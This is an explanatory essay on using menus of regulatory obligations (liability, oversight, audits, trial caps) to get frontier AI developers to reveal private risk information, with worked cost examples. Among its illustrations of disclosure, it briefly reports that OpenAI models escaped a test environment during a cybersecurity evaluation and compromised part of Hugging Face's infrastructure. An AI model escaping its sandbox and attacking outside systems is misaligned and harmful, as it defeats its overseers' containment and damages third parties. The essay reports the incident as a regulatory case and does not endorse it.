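# Menus of obligations for getting frontier AI developers to reveal private information about risk

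## What a menu of obligations is and what regulators do not know

Under a menu of obligations, a government writes several packages of duties and benefits and requires each company to choose one. The regulator learns something from the choice about the company that it could not observe directly. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s for monopolies such as power and telephone companies, whose true costs regulators could not see. Regulators face a similar problem with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies know far more than any government about how dangerous their models are and how well they can control them.

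Suppose two frontier developers have each finished a new model. The law requires both to publish a statement of the model's risks and safeguards, and both state that the model is safe to release. The first developer is right, but the second has seen its model give real help with a cyberattack in internal tests, has not fixed the problem, and has described the tests vaguely enough to leave it out. As long as nobody can catch the omission, both companies have the same incentive to write a favorable statement, and an official who reads the two documents cannot tell which company to worry about.

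Suppose the law offers developers a choice. A developer may release its model at once if it first gives outside testers full access and agrees to pay a heavy fine for any serious problem they find. Or it may keep the testers out and sell only to a limited set of customers for six months. The developer with the sound model expects the testers to find nothing, so it expects to pay little if it releases at once. The other expects to be fined. If the regulator has set the fine and the length of the limited release correctly, the first developer will choose testing, the second will choose limited sales, and the regulator can tell them apart.

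### What developers know

The omitted test result is private information, meaning a fact that one party knows and the other cannot observe. Frontier developers have a lot of it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what governments would need from them, including details of current and upcoming training runs, safety test results, near misses, signs of dangerous capabilities, and failures of a company's own safety procedures. Outsiders cannot see some of this because developers use their models before announcing them. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues), Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

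Outsiders can get non-public information about frontier AI developers, but mostly with the developer's consent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored them. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the European Commission's AI Office, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* recounts. Neither case suggests that these companies are especially secretive, but a regulator that depends on consent will learn the least about the developer that has the most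 to hide.

Economists use the term "type" for the private fact about a company that matters for a decision. A developer's type might be the probability that its model causes a catastrophe, or its safety competence, meaning how cheaply and reliably it can reduce that probability. In the example above, one company is a safe type and the other is a risky type.

In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), Roger Myerson set out the standard distinction between two problems that hidden facts cause. Adverse selection is the problem of getting people to share private information honestly. For example, a risky developer might sign up for a fast-release track that the regulator wrote for safe ones. Moral hazard is the problem of getting people to make an effort that nobody can monitor. For example, a developer might promise to watch its model around the clock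 and then assign the job to one engineer. AI regulators face both problems at once because they cannot observe a developer's costs, motives or daily conduct, and Fryer points out in *The Economics of Regulating AI* that the developer knows this and acts on it. A menu mainly addresses adverse selection. It helps with moral hazard only where an option ties the developer's reward to a result that the effort affects.

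Economists call the outcome separation when different types choose different options, as when the safe developer invites the testers in and the risky one accepts the delay. If different types choose the same option, as with the two identical safety statements, the outcome is called pooling, and the regulator learns nothing. The textbook case of separation is insurance. Healthy people tend to prefer a policy with a low premium and a high deductible (the part of each bill that the customer pays), while people who expect to be ill prefer the reverse. Econlib's *Joseph E. Stiglitz* summarizes an analysis by Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz in which the kind of policy people buy depends on their risk category.

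The insurer in that example never has to examine anyone, but it must be able to check medical bills when they arrive, because the deductible only costs customers who later have bills. A fact is verifiable if an auditor or a court can establish it, so that rewards and penalties can depend on it. An auditor can verify from a developer's records whether it ran a required test before release, but for now usually cannot verify whether the developer's next model would deceive its users in a situation nobody has tried.

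### The revelation principle

A regulator could use many rules other than a menu, such as licenses, hearings, surprise inspections, or a mixture of them. It does not need to examine them all because, by the revelation principle, a menu can achieve whatever any of these rules can achieve when companies act in their own interest, with each type of company willingly picking the option meant for it. Economists call such a menu incentive compatible.

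The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) gives the proof in a paragraph. Applied to AI, it starts with a regulator that takes any rule, however complicated, and works out how a safe developer would behave under it and what treatment that developer would receive. The regulator does the same for a risky developer, including any lies it would find worth telling. It then replaces the rule with a menu of those two treatments. The risky developer will not want the safe developer's option, because it could have had that treatment under the old rule by behaving as the safe developer did, and it preferred not to. The same reasoning applies to the safe developer. Each picks its own option, and the result is what the old rule would have produced.

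This argument does not guarantee that a menu will separate safe developers from risky ones. If both developers file the same statement under the old rule and receive the same treatment, the equivalent menu has two identical options. The principle is most useful for finding limits, because if no menu can separate the two types, no other procedure can either. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes, honest choice is one stable outcome of an incentive-compatible menu, but the principle does not rule out others, some of which may be much worse.

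Being honest about private information usually means giving something up, and Myerson shows how much in a small example. A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at either $100 or $20. Each value is equally likely, and each side knows only its own. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever a trade would benefit both, sets a price halfway between the two. This plan fails because a seller whose true value is $0 gains by lying. Telling the truth brings an expected profit of $30 (a price of $10 or $50, with equal chances), while claiming a value of $80 brings $45 (a price of $90 half the time and no sale otherwise).

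The mediator can repair the plan by making the lie less attractive. When exactly one side is eager to trade, the mediator now allows the trade only five times in six, and moves the price from $90 to $80 if the seller is the reluctant one and from $10 to $20 if the buyer is. The eager seller now expects $33.33 whether lying or telling the truth, and so has no reason to lie. The drawback is that one time in twelve, a trade that would have benefited both sides does not happen. A regulator that wants honest choices from AI developers should expect a similar loss, perhaps because safe models reach the market later than they needed to.

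### What the principle takes for granted

The principle assumes, among other things, that the regulator keeps its word. In Myerson's account, everyone reports in confidence to a trustworthy mediator, who then does exactly what the plan prescribes. This is harder to assume of a government agency. An agency that has just learned which developer is the risky one will feel pressure to go beyond the menu, and developers who foresee this will consider the later crackdown when they choose. Governments also revise their rules. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) observes that officials periodically review even established regulatory policies and usually have some discretion when they do.

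The theory also assumes that the company knows its own type. A power company more or less knows its costs, but a frontier developer may not know its risks comparably well. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes that nobody knows the social cost of a new model and that developers are more optimistic about it than the public. The paper cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who expects long-term risks that are "probably hard to precisely imagine and model." In that case, a menu reveals only what a developer believes about its risk. A company that sincerely believes its dangerous model is safe will pick the option for safe companies, and no incentive for honesty will prevent this. This assumption is probably the one that fits AI least well, but menus could still be useful, because a developer can be wrong about the ultimate danger and still know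 far better than the regulator what its tests found and how much it spends on safeguards.

Finally, the regulator has to enforce the options using imperfect tests. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) treats AI regulation as a menu of licenses. Each provider pays an entry fee, and each license lets it charge more or less for its service depending on how its model performs in tests. If the regulator sets the terms well, a provider that expects to fail cannot earn back the fee and chooses to stay out. But the regulator sees the model's behavior only on a limited sample of cases, and a model that fails on one sample may pass on another. The sample may also differ from the cases the model encounters in actual use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that tests before release do not always predict how a model behaves afterward, according to CADE's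 summary, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

### Disclosure orders, risk tiers and taxes on harm

Governments have more familiar tools for dealing with hidden risk, but a menu uses the company's own choice differently from each of them.

A disclosure order imposes the same duty to report on every company it covers. California's SB 53 is the leading example for frontier AI. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as leaving developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. Where those checks work, the regulator doesn't need a menu to learn the facts. Some economists argue that companies will disclose without being ordered to if they can prove what they disclose, because the safest will do so to stand out, then the next safest, until only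 the least safe stay silent. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) doubts that this holds for AI, because developers can pick which benchmark results to publish and what to put in a model card, the summary document that accompanies a model. It also notes that mandatory labels helped with consumer goods, where the law made sellers show the bad attributes along with the good. Disclosure orders are weak when it comes to facts that officials can neither check nor force into a standard format.

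With risk tiers, the regulator sorts developers by traits it can already see. For instance, a since-revoked order by President Biden applied reporting duties to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Two developers that use the same amount of computing fall in the same tier even if one is careful and the other reckless. With a menu, each developer sorts itself by choosing among sets of obligations, using knowledge the regulator lacks.

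A tax on harm charges a company for the damage it does to others, so that the company takes that damage into account. If the company judges the odds correctly, the regulator does not need to know its type. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 billion, and the public puts its probability at 10% while the developer puts it at 1%. A tax equal to the damage should give the developer an expected cost of $100 million, but this developer expects to pay only $10 million. To correct for the optimism, the regulator would have to raise the tax tenfold, and it could only work out that figure if it knew what the developer privately believes. For this reason, Guerreiro and colleagues find that taxes on expected or actual harm generally fail.

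Their own proposal also does without a menu. The regulator either allows release or requires a trial on a limited number of users, then uses the results to decide whether to permit wider release. These decisions do not depend on the developer's beliefs, which is an advantage, and for harms that show up quickly among a few users this may well be the better tool. But it relies on the trial to produce the evidence, and in the model some uncertainty remains after every trial, partly because a system's full consequences may emerge only over the long run.

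### Hidden costs and hidden catastrophes

The theory of menus grew out of an easier problem, how to regulate monopolies. For decades regulators had limited monopolies to a fixed rate of return. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that this gave a company no real motive to economize, since regulators let its prices rise with its costs. In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, Baron and Myerson (1982) asked what a regulator should do if it has to rely on the company's own report of its costs. In 1986 Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole extended the question to companies that could also reduce their efforts without the regulator seeing it, and answered it with a menu of contracts.

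Laffont and Tirole's regulator cannot see how efficient the company is or how hard it works, but it can see what the company spent, so each contract can make payment depend on that spending. A later check can also catch a false report. In Baron and Besanko's *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (1984), the regulator audits a company that reports high costs and orders a refund if the realized costs are lower than the report implied.

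Catastrophic risk seldom leaves such a record. Suppose one developer's models carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and another's carry a 0.01% chance. Over five years, the first has about a 95% chance of causing no catastrophe, and the second nearly 100%. A regulator that initially thought a developer equally likely to be either type would, after five years without a catastrophe, put the odds at about 51 to 49 in favor of the safer type. The regulator would learn much more from a catastrophe, but by then a refund would be of little use. To hold a developer to its choice before then, the regulator has to base the options on things it can observe, such as test results, security logs and minor incidents. A developer can do well on all of these without reducing the larger risk.

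## Deciding which private fact the menu should reveal

Before writing any options, a regulator has to decide what it wants to find out. At least three hidden facts could matter: how dangerous a model is (the chance that it causes serious harm if the developer releases it), how competent the developer is at safety, and what the developer believes about the danger, which may be far from the truth.

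A developer can do well on one of these and badly on another, as in this invented example of three companies, each about to release a model.

| Developer | True chance of a serious incident | Developer's own estimate | Cost of halving the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 4% | $10 million |
| B | 1% | 1% | $100 million |
| C | 4% | 1% | $100 million |

Suppose each developer may either release its model at once and pay $1 billion if an incident follows, or limit sales for six months, which costs $20 million in lost revenue but involves no further payment. Developer A expects to pay $40 million if it releases the model as it is, or $30 million if it halves the risk first, so it limits sales. B and C each expect to pay only $10 million if they release at once, so both do. In this case the choice sorted the developers by what they believe about their risk, and as a result the regulator slowed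 the most competent developer and allowed one of the two most dangerous models to be released at once.

A different menu could identify A, for instance by offering faster approval to any developer that halves its risk within three months. But no menu can separate B from C, because they hold the same belief and face the same costs, so every option appeals equally to both. They differ only in a danger that C does not know about, which only a test could reveal.

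### Capping the trial instead of asking for beliefs

Guerreiro and colleagues show how a regulator could manage without knowing a developer's belief about risk, even though that belief drives the decision to release. Optimistic developers expect to pay too little under a tax on actual harm, so the natural fix is to charge the tax in advance, using the regulator's own estimate of the harm. But an optimist also underestimates the harm that will fall on itself and overestimates the odds that a trial will turn out well, so the regulator would have to charge optimists more. Developers will all claim to be pessimistic to lower their tax if the regulator asks what they believe, and a single rate for everyone can at best be right on average.

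Their own proposal, a limited trial before wider release, caps the number of users instead. The regulator requires the trial only when the uncertainty about harm is high. The best size for the trial, up to a maximum of κ, is

users in the trial = κ × (αΛN/κ)<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>

Here N is the size of the whole population, and κ is the number of users at which a trial is certain to be informative. The number α, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly the chance of learning something falls as the trial gets smaller. Λ is the expected later gain per person from learning, divided by the net expected harm of adding one more user now.

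Suppose the population is 100 million, κ is 1 million, α is 0.5 and the regulator estimates Λ at 0.004. For the regulator, the best trial has 40,000 users and a 20% chance of being informative. Developers estimate a higher Λ because they are optimistic and ignore most of the harm to other people. A developer that estimates Λ at 0.008 would want 160,000 users, and one that estimates it at 0.01 would want 250,000. If the regulator caps the trial at 40,000 users, both developers will run the trial the regulator wants, and the regulator doesn't need to find out which developer is more optimistic.

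This result depends on every developer wanting a larger trial than society does. A developer much more worried than the regulator might run a smaller trial, and the regulator would learn less than it hoped. The result also requires that harm grow with the number of users and that the developer be able to reverse the release. If the developer cannot reverse it, a trial has no value in the theoretical model, and the regulator should permit or forbid release without one. The result would fail if a thief copied the AI model during the trial or a single user built a weapon with it.

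Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that everyone sees the trial results and that the two sides honestly disagree. They say their trials are not meant to sort developers by type, so their model is of little use for a developer that already knows about a flaw and hopes the trial will miss it. They also judge outcomes by society's beliefs, so if the optimistic developer is right and the rule holds back a good product, they still count this outcome as the best one.

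They recall that when they first presented the paper, people often found it implausible that a company would restrict its own release to learn about the risks. They now cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Claude Mythos that Anthropic announced in April 2026, as the kind of trial they had described. The case supports one part of the theory, that a developer may hold back voluntarily if it expects to suffer enough of the harm itself. It is not evidence for the regulatory rule, because Anthropic chose the limits, and in the model an unregulated developer makes the trial too large.

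### Quotas and speed limits

Developers also learn privately as they build, and a regulator may not know what they are learning or how fast. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) looked for the rule that gives the regulator the best guaranteed result whatever the developer learns. Their rule charges a fixed entry fee, adds no tax on development up to a set limit, and bans development beyond it. For AI, the limit might be set on the amount of computation used in training.

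Suppose a developer will keep scaling up as long as it is at least 90% sure that the technology is safe, while the regulator would insist on 99%. If its confidence drops below 90%, the developer stops, as the regulator would want. A tax on each step would only interfere with this decision, by giving the developer reasons to stop that are unrelated to safety. At 95%, the developer continues although the regulator would want it to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. The regulator cannot distinguish it from the 99% confidence that would justify continuing, so the quota stops the developer in both cases.

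Weak optimism is most dangerous when harms are rare and extreme, because each month without harm makes the developer a little more confident, perhaps just enough to take another step. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator's losses can grow without limit unless there is a hard stop. The regulator can adjust the quota over time and still get the best guarantee, as long as the adjustments depend only on what the regulator itself has learned.

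They also prove that asking the developer for reports cannot improve the guarantee, because the worst case under the quota is a developer that learns nothing and so has nothing to report. This is a strong result against menus, but it concerns only the worst case. Where developers do learn something, a menu that got the 99% developer to identify itself could do better than a quota that stops everyone.

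Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add the passage of time. Developers can learn by scaling up, which they cannot undo, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. The regulator works out the path it would follow if it controlled the technology and had only its own information, then forbids the developer to get ahead of that path at any date. A developer that goes slower than the limit has usually seen bad news or wants to wait in case some arrives, and the regulator, being more cautious, also benefits from the delay. This benefit is guaranteed however the developer learns, as long as the developer is more willing to take risks than the regulator. Such a limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to replace later. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limits should be, who should set them or how to enforce them.

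All these rules work because the regulator knows which way the developer will err. The developer will want too many users or too much speed, so the regulator can cap either one without measuring how far the developer would overshoot. Where the direction of error is known, a menu adds little to the decision on release, provided that the regulator can count users or computation and knows enough about the danger to set a sensible limit.

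Limits are less useful for handling differences in competence. Suppose a trial with 40,000 users exposes the same flaw in two developers' models, and one developer could fix it in a week while the other would need a year. A regulator that knew this could let the first developer try again soon and send inspectors to the second, but a common limit applies equally to both. A developer also knows its own competence better than it knows the chance of a catastrophe. Competence is therefore probably the best target for a menu, with danger left to tests and optimism to limits.

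### Developers that choose not to look

A menu can also get a developer to reveal dangers it has already found in its own tests, but the menu's terms affect whether the developer runs those tests. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has a serious flaw, and outside testers are certain to find the flaw if it exists. The developer can release at once and pay $100 million if they find it, or limit sales at a cost of $20 million. Without testing, it would limit sales, because the expected fine from releasing is $30 million. If it runs its own test first, it only has to limit sales when it finds the flaw, which lowers its expected cost to $6 million, so the test is worth up to $14 million to the developer.

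Suppose the regulator softens the menu, so that the fine is $25 million and limited sales cost $5 million. The same test is worth only $3.5 million, and a developer that would have to spend $5 million on it will not run it. Szalay's *Contracts with endogenous information* summarizes similar findings from research on procurement, where a buyer who wants a well-informed seller should offer "high powered" incentives, meaning that the seller's reward depends heavily on the result. Lewis and Sappington's *Information management in incentive problems* (1997) found that paying an agent to gather planning information leads to contracts with extreme rewards, and that the distortions disappear if different agents do the planning and the production. This is an argument for having outside evaluators run the AI tests, although they would need their own reasons to be thorough.

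A buyer sometimes prefers that a seller not investigate a job before accepting it. *Gathering Information before Signing a Contract* (Crémer and Khalil, 1992) considers a seller who can pay to find out whether a job will go badly, and refuse it if so. The buyer gains nothing from this, so it offers a contract that gives the seller no reason to investigate. A safety test is different because its result can stop a dangerous release. A regulator that copied this kind of contract would save developers the cost of testing but lose the information it needed.

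Cremer, Khalil and Rochet (1998), in *Strategic information gathering before a contract is offered*, found that when an agent must investigate before seeing the offer or not at all, and the cost is moderate, it investigates only some of the time. A regulator that publishes its menu after developers have finished testing therefore cannot assume that a developer's confident choice is based on a test.

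A duty to disclose can discourage a developer from testing for risks. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that a seller under such a duty can escape liability either by disclosing what it learns or by not learning it. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has an 80% chance of a good result, which would add $5 million to sales, and a 20% chance of a bad one, which would cut them by $20 million. If the developer has to publish the result, the expected gain and loss in sales cancel out, so it expects to lose the $1 million it spent on the test. If it may withhold a bad result, and customers assume that a silent developer never tested, it expects to gain $3 million. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show that companies learn more about their products' risks when disclosure is voluntary, and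 that this could make society better off even though customers hear less of the bad news.

Theorists disagree about when disclosure should be mandatory. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to investigate, and that sellers should have to disclose. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure does not give the best outcome if owners know more than buyers before they investigate. Frontier developers know more than outsiders before they run a given test, so the later result seems closer to their situation.

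Fines and bans can also discourage a company from looking for harm. *Regulation and responsible innovation*, by Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, models a company that can investigate harm only by taking resources away from development, and a regulator that can investigate only once the product is on sale. In this model, the company has no reason to investigate when the rules lead the regulator to act efficiently. If the expected harm is not large, the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, so evidence can only lead to a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such products. Evidence could then get the ban lifted, but the fines needed for efficient regulation would take all the profit.

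To get the company to investigate, the rules have to either allow bans without proof when the expected harm is small or lower fines when it is large. Either change means accepting some bad decisions by the regulator. Figueroa and colleagues mention OpenAI, which promised 20% of its computing resources to a team on long-term risks, did not deliver them, and disbanded the team. Their model mainly concerns products that companies cannot easily change once they discover the harm, such as asbestos. An AI developer can often retrain a model or add filters, which gives it another reason to investigate.

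A developer that has looked for risks may still keep bad news to itself. *Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) studies a manager whose agent gets an early, private sign of whether a project is likely to succeed. The manager can get a warning from the agent without giving anything up only if it will not lead her to intervene in a way that affects the outcome. When she does intervene, the outcome depends less on the agent's earlier effort, so rewarding success does less to encourage that effort. A safety regulator wants warnings so that it can intervene, and should therefore expect to give something up to get them.

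A regulator can avoid part of the problem by requiring the test as well as the disclosure, since it can verify whether the developer ran the test. This works only for tests that the regulator can name in advance. For other tests, the regulator could fine developers much less for flaws they report before outside testers find them.

### Looking safe and looking powerful

Customers and investors may also see which option a developer picks, and they do not always want what the regulator wants. In the working-paper version of their article, Polinsky and Shavell observe that companies have an incentive to reveal good news about product risks and prefer to hide bad news, which would reduce demand and prices. With frontier AI, the same fact can be both good and bad news. For example, a model's skill at finding flaws in software worries the regulator but makes the model more attractive to security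 companies.

A company faces what economists call countervailing incentives when it gains by exaggerating a fact to one audience and playing it down to another. A developer can face them even within one government. Under the belief-adjusted tax that Guerreiro and colleagues reject, it would want to sound worried about risk when officials calculated the tax and confident when they decided whether to allow release.

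Investors' reactions to a developer's choice can spoil a menu if they are worth more than the strict option costs. Suppose the strict option, intended for powerful and dangerous models, costs a developer $20 million in delays. If investors take that choice as a sign of an exceptional model and value the company at $30 million more, a developer with a modest, harmless model will choose the strict option too, and the menu will no longer distinguish the two developers (pooling). If the investors' reaction is worth only $5 million, the modest developer will stay with the lenient option. The developer with the powerful model still gains the $5 million, so the regulator can offer it $5 million less to accept the strict duties. The regulator could keep the choices confidential, but investors would notice a delayed release anyway, and outsiders would find it harder to check the regulator's work.

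Regulators, customers and investors all prefer developers that are competent at safety, so every developer will claim to be competent. To identify those that are, the regulator needs an option that only a competent developer can meet cheaply, such as a commitment to fix any serious flaw within a week or take the model offline.

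## Writing options that safe and risky developers choose differently

A regulator can use an option to tell developers apart only if the option costs some of them more than others. Suppose a regulator writes a light option for safe developers, with duties that cost $5 million a year, and a heavy option for risky ones, with supervision that costs $100 million. Both kinds will choose the light option, because it costs a risky developer no more than a safe one. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, describe the same failure in a model where a buyer cannot see a supplier's costs. When the buyer offers the two contracts that would be ideal if it could see them, the low-cost supplier takes the contract meant for the high-cost one.

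To fix the menu, the regulator has to add a condition to the light option that would be expensive for a risky developer. It could make the developer pay in full for any harm, or appoint an auditor who can impose a heavy fine. Either can work, but the same option may attract safe developers on one menu and risky ones on another.

Suppose that two developers differ only in their chance of causing a serious harm, and that each privately knows its own chance. This case has the simplest arithmetic, but the same conditions apply when developers differ in safety competence.

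### The conditions in symbols

Let X be the option meant for the safe developer and Y the option meant for the risky one. Write C<sub>S</sub>(X) for what X costs the safe developer in an average year, including any fines and damages it expects to pay, and C<sub>R</sub>(X) for what X costs the risky developer. The menu is incentive compatible if each developer finds its own option at least as cheap as the other:

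C<sub>S</sub>(X) ≤ C<sub>S</sub>(Y)

C<sub>R</sub>(Y) ≤ C<sub>R</sub>(X)

Each developer must also prefer its option to leaving. Let V<sub>S</sub> and V<sub>R</sub> be the most that each would pay per year to keep operating under the regulator's rules, instead of withdrawing its model or moving abroad. The participation constraints are then:

C<sub>S</sub>(X) ≤ V<sub>S</sub>

C<sub>R</sub>(Y) ≤ V<sub>R</sub>

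Baron and Myerson imposed equivalent requirements on their monopolist, which had to make no loss and have no reason to misstate its costs.

A law can fail the participation constraint without anyone intending it. Fryer says he works with companies that gave up hiring algorithms because of the legal exposure, although the algorithms were better than people alone at choosing on merit. If he is right, the law drove out a product it should have kept. A regulator that wants the risky developer to leave can offer a single option that only the safe developer will accept, with not releasing a model as the only alternative. Laffont and Martimort call this a shutdown policy, and its drawback is that the public loses whatever good the excluded developer would have done.

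Adding the two incentive compatibility conditions together and rearranging gives a test that a regulator can apply to any pair of options:

C<sub>R</sub>(X) − C<sub>S</sub>(X) ≥ C<sub>R</sub>(Y) − C<sub>S</sub>(Y)

Each side of this inequality is a cost gap, meaning how much more an option costs the risky developer than the safe one. The safe developer's option, X, must have the larger gap. In the failed menu above, both gaps were zero. If X has the larger gap, the regulator can always adjust the fixed cost of one option so that each developer chooses the option meant for it. The range of fixed costs that achieves this is as wide as the difference between the gaps.

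Single crossing makes the gaps predictable. Suppose options differ only in a fixed yearly cost F and in the share s of any harm that the developer must pay for. A developer with a yearly chance p of causing a harm H then expects to pay F + spH a year. If H is $10 billion, raising s by 0.1 costs a developer with a 0.1% chance of harm $1 million a year and one with a 2% chance $20 million. Whatever the starting values of F and s, the safe developer needs a smaller cut in its fixed cost than the risky developer does to accept the same increase in liability.

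The name comes from a graph in which one line joins all the combinations of F and s that the safe developer finds equally costly, and another does the same for the risky developer. The lines have different slopes and cross only once. Laffont and Martimort show that in such cases incentive compatibility determines the order of the options, regardless of what the buyer or regulator prefers. In their model, the low-cost supplier must produce at least as much as the high-cost one; similarly, the safe developer here must carry at least as much liability as the risky one.

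Single crossing can fail. A few outside tests might cost a safe developer less than a risky one, but a long program of tests might cost the safe developer more because it has many more models. The regulator could not then assume that a stricter testing duty would deter the risky developer more.

### Example A: liability or oversight

Suppose a serious harm would cost $10 billion, and its yearly chance is 0.1% at the safe developer and 2% at the risky one. The regulator offers both developers two options. Under the liability option, a developer spends $20 million a year on compliance and pays in full for any harm. Under the oversight option, it spends $100 million a year on close supervision and pays nothing if harm occurs.

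The safe developer expects to pay $10 million a year for harm, which brings its total cost under liability to $30 million. Oversight would cost $100 million, so it chooses liability. The risky developer expects to pay $200 million for harm, which brings its total cost under liability to $220 million, so it chooses oversight.

The regulator needs only a rough idea of how dangerous each type of developer is to design this menu, because the two developers would choose differently if oversight cost anything between $30 million and $220 million. But the regulator also learns only roughly how dangerous they are. The two options cost the same for a developer with a 0.8% chance of harm, so when a developer chooses liability, the regulator learns only that the developer puts its own chance below 0.8%.

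A dangerous developer that sincerely believes it is safe will pick the wrong option from any menu. In this one, it will choose liability, which leaves it unmonitored.

### Example B: liability or audit

Now suppose the regulator keeps the liability option unchanged but replaces oversight with an audit. The audit option costs $5 million a year, plus a $500 million fine if the auditor finds a risk that the developer did not disclose. The auditor has a 60% chance of finding one at the risky developer and a 2% chance of raising a false alarm at the safe one. A developer that passes the audit has no further liability.

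| Option | Cost to the safe developer | Cost to the risky developer | Cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | $100 million | $100 million | $0 |
| Liability | $20 million + $10 million = $30 million | $20 million + $200 million = $220 million | $190 million |
| Audit | $5 million + $10 million = $15 million | $5 million + $300 million = $305 million | $290 million |

The safe developer takes the audit, which would cost it $15 million, compared with $30 million for liability. The risky developer takes liability, which would cost it $220 million, compared with $305 million for the audit. Liability attracted the safe developer in Example A and now attracts the risky one, although neither the liability option nor the developers have changed.

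The reversal occurs because liability has a larger cost gap than oversight but a smaller one than the audit. The safe developer therefore chooses liability when the alternative is oversight, and the risky developer chooses it when the alternative is the audit. A regulator cannot tell whether a developer that chose liability is safe or risky without considering the alternative. If the regulator offered all three options, the safe developer would choose the audit and the risky one would choose oversight.

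The audit menu is more fragile than the oversight menu. The difference between the gaps is $100 million, compared with $190 million in Example A, and it is split unevenly. The risky developer would lose $85 million by switching to the audit, but the safe developer would lose only $15 million by switching to liability. The menu also depends on the auditor's skill. If the chance of detection falls below 43%, the audit costs the risky developer less than $220 million, so both developers choose it. A larger fine would lower that threshold but make false alarms more expensive for the safe developer.

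On the other hand, the audit menu works better when a developer is wrong about its own safety. A company that mistakenly believes it is safe will volunteer for the audit, and an auditor who looks for dangers as well as concealment has a good chance of correcting the mistake.

### Fryer's two versions

In a March 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article, the Harvard economist Roland Fryer proposed a menu of this kind for AI companies. He thinks governments are writing rules for an industry they do not understand, and he wants companies to sort themselves instead.

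His article describes two different roles for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful. In one passage, he intends strict liability for safe firms. In his two-option illustration, however, safe firms accept full transparency to a certified auditor in return for lighter duties, and risky firms choose strict liability to avoid the auditor. Examples A and B show that either arrangement is possible, but both cannot hold for the same pair of options, because liability cannot have both the larger and the smaller cost gap.

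If liability is the option meant for safe firms, the alternative has to be something like oversight, which costs safe and risky firms about the same. Oversight must cost more than liability would cost a safe firm, but less than liability would cost a risky one. Firms must also have a fairly accurate idea of their own risk, since no auditor will check those that choose liability. They must also be able to pay for the harm they cause, and many could not pay for a $10 billion disaster.

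The illustration works only with a good auditor and a fine large enough that the two developers' costs differ more under the audit than under liability. The second requirement conflicts with another part of Fryer's design, which sets the penalties under strict liability equal to the full social cost of the harm. Suppose the harm in Example B would cost $20 billion instead of $10 billion. Liability would then cost the risky developer $420 million a year, so it would risk the audit at $305 million instead. The safe developer would also choose the audit, and the regulator could no longer tell them apart. With a $500 million fine, this happens whenever the harm exceeds $14.25 billion.

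The regulator could restore separation by raising the fine to at least $692 million. But it would have to keep adjusting the fine as its estimate of the worst possible harm changed, and for frontier AI that estimate is extremely uncertain. Under the oversight menu, by contrast, a larger harm gives the risky developer more reason to accept oversight, and the safe developer still chooses liability until the harm reaches $80 billion. For catastrophic risks, a menu that gives liability to safe developers is therefore easier to write, as long as those developers can pay.

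Fryer also suggests a provisional option for firms that are still learning how their systems behave. For example, a new company might think it is equally likely to be the safe type or the risky type, and be able to find out only through a year of closely watched trials. It is difficult to write such an option so that risky firms won't use it to hide their risk.

Under the oversight menu, this company expects liability to cost $125 million a year, halfway between $30 million and $220 million. Without a provisional option, it would choose oversight and pay $200 million over two years. If it spent the first year in trials, it could choose correctly in the second, at an average cost of $65 million, so it would pay up to $135 million for the provisional year. A developer that already knows it is risky would pay at most $100 million, the price of the year of oversight it avoids. A provisional year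 that costs between $100 million and $135 million will therefore attract only the company that is still learning.

A fixed price does not work with the audit menu. The uncertain company would now pay up to $132.5 million for the provisional year, but the developer that knows it is risky would pay up to $220 million to escape liability for a year. Any price that the uncertain company would accept would also attract the risky one. Keeping full liability in force during the trials solves this problem. The risky developer would then save nothing by posing as a learner, and the uncertain company would still take part as long as the trials added less than $7.5 million to its costs.

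### Adding a third developer

Real regulators will face more than two types of developer. Suppose a third developer has a 0.5% chance of causing the $10 billion harm. Under the oversight menu, it expects liability to cost $70 million, so it chooses liability like the safe developer, although it is five times as dangerous. Under the audit menu, if the auditor has a 20% chance of finding an undisclosed risk, the third developer expects the audit to cost $105 million, so it chooses liability like the risky developer.

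Because liability satisfies single crossing, the regulator can separate all three developers by adding an intermediate option to the oversight menu. Suppose this option has a fixed cost of $35 million and makes the developer pay for half of any harm. It would cost the safe developer $40 million, the middle one $60 million and the risky one $135 million. The safe developer stays with full liability at $30 million, the risky one stays with oversight at $100 million, and the middle one moves to the new option.

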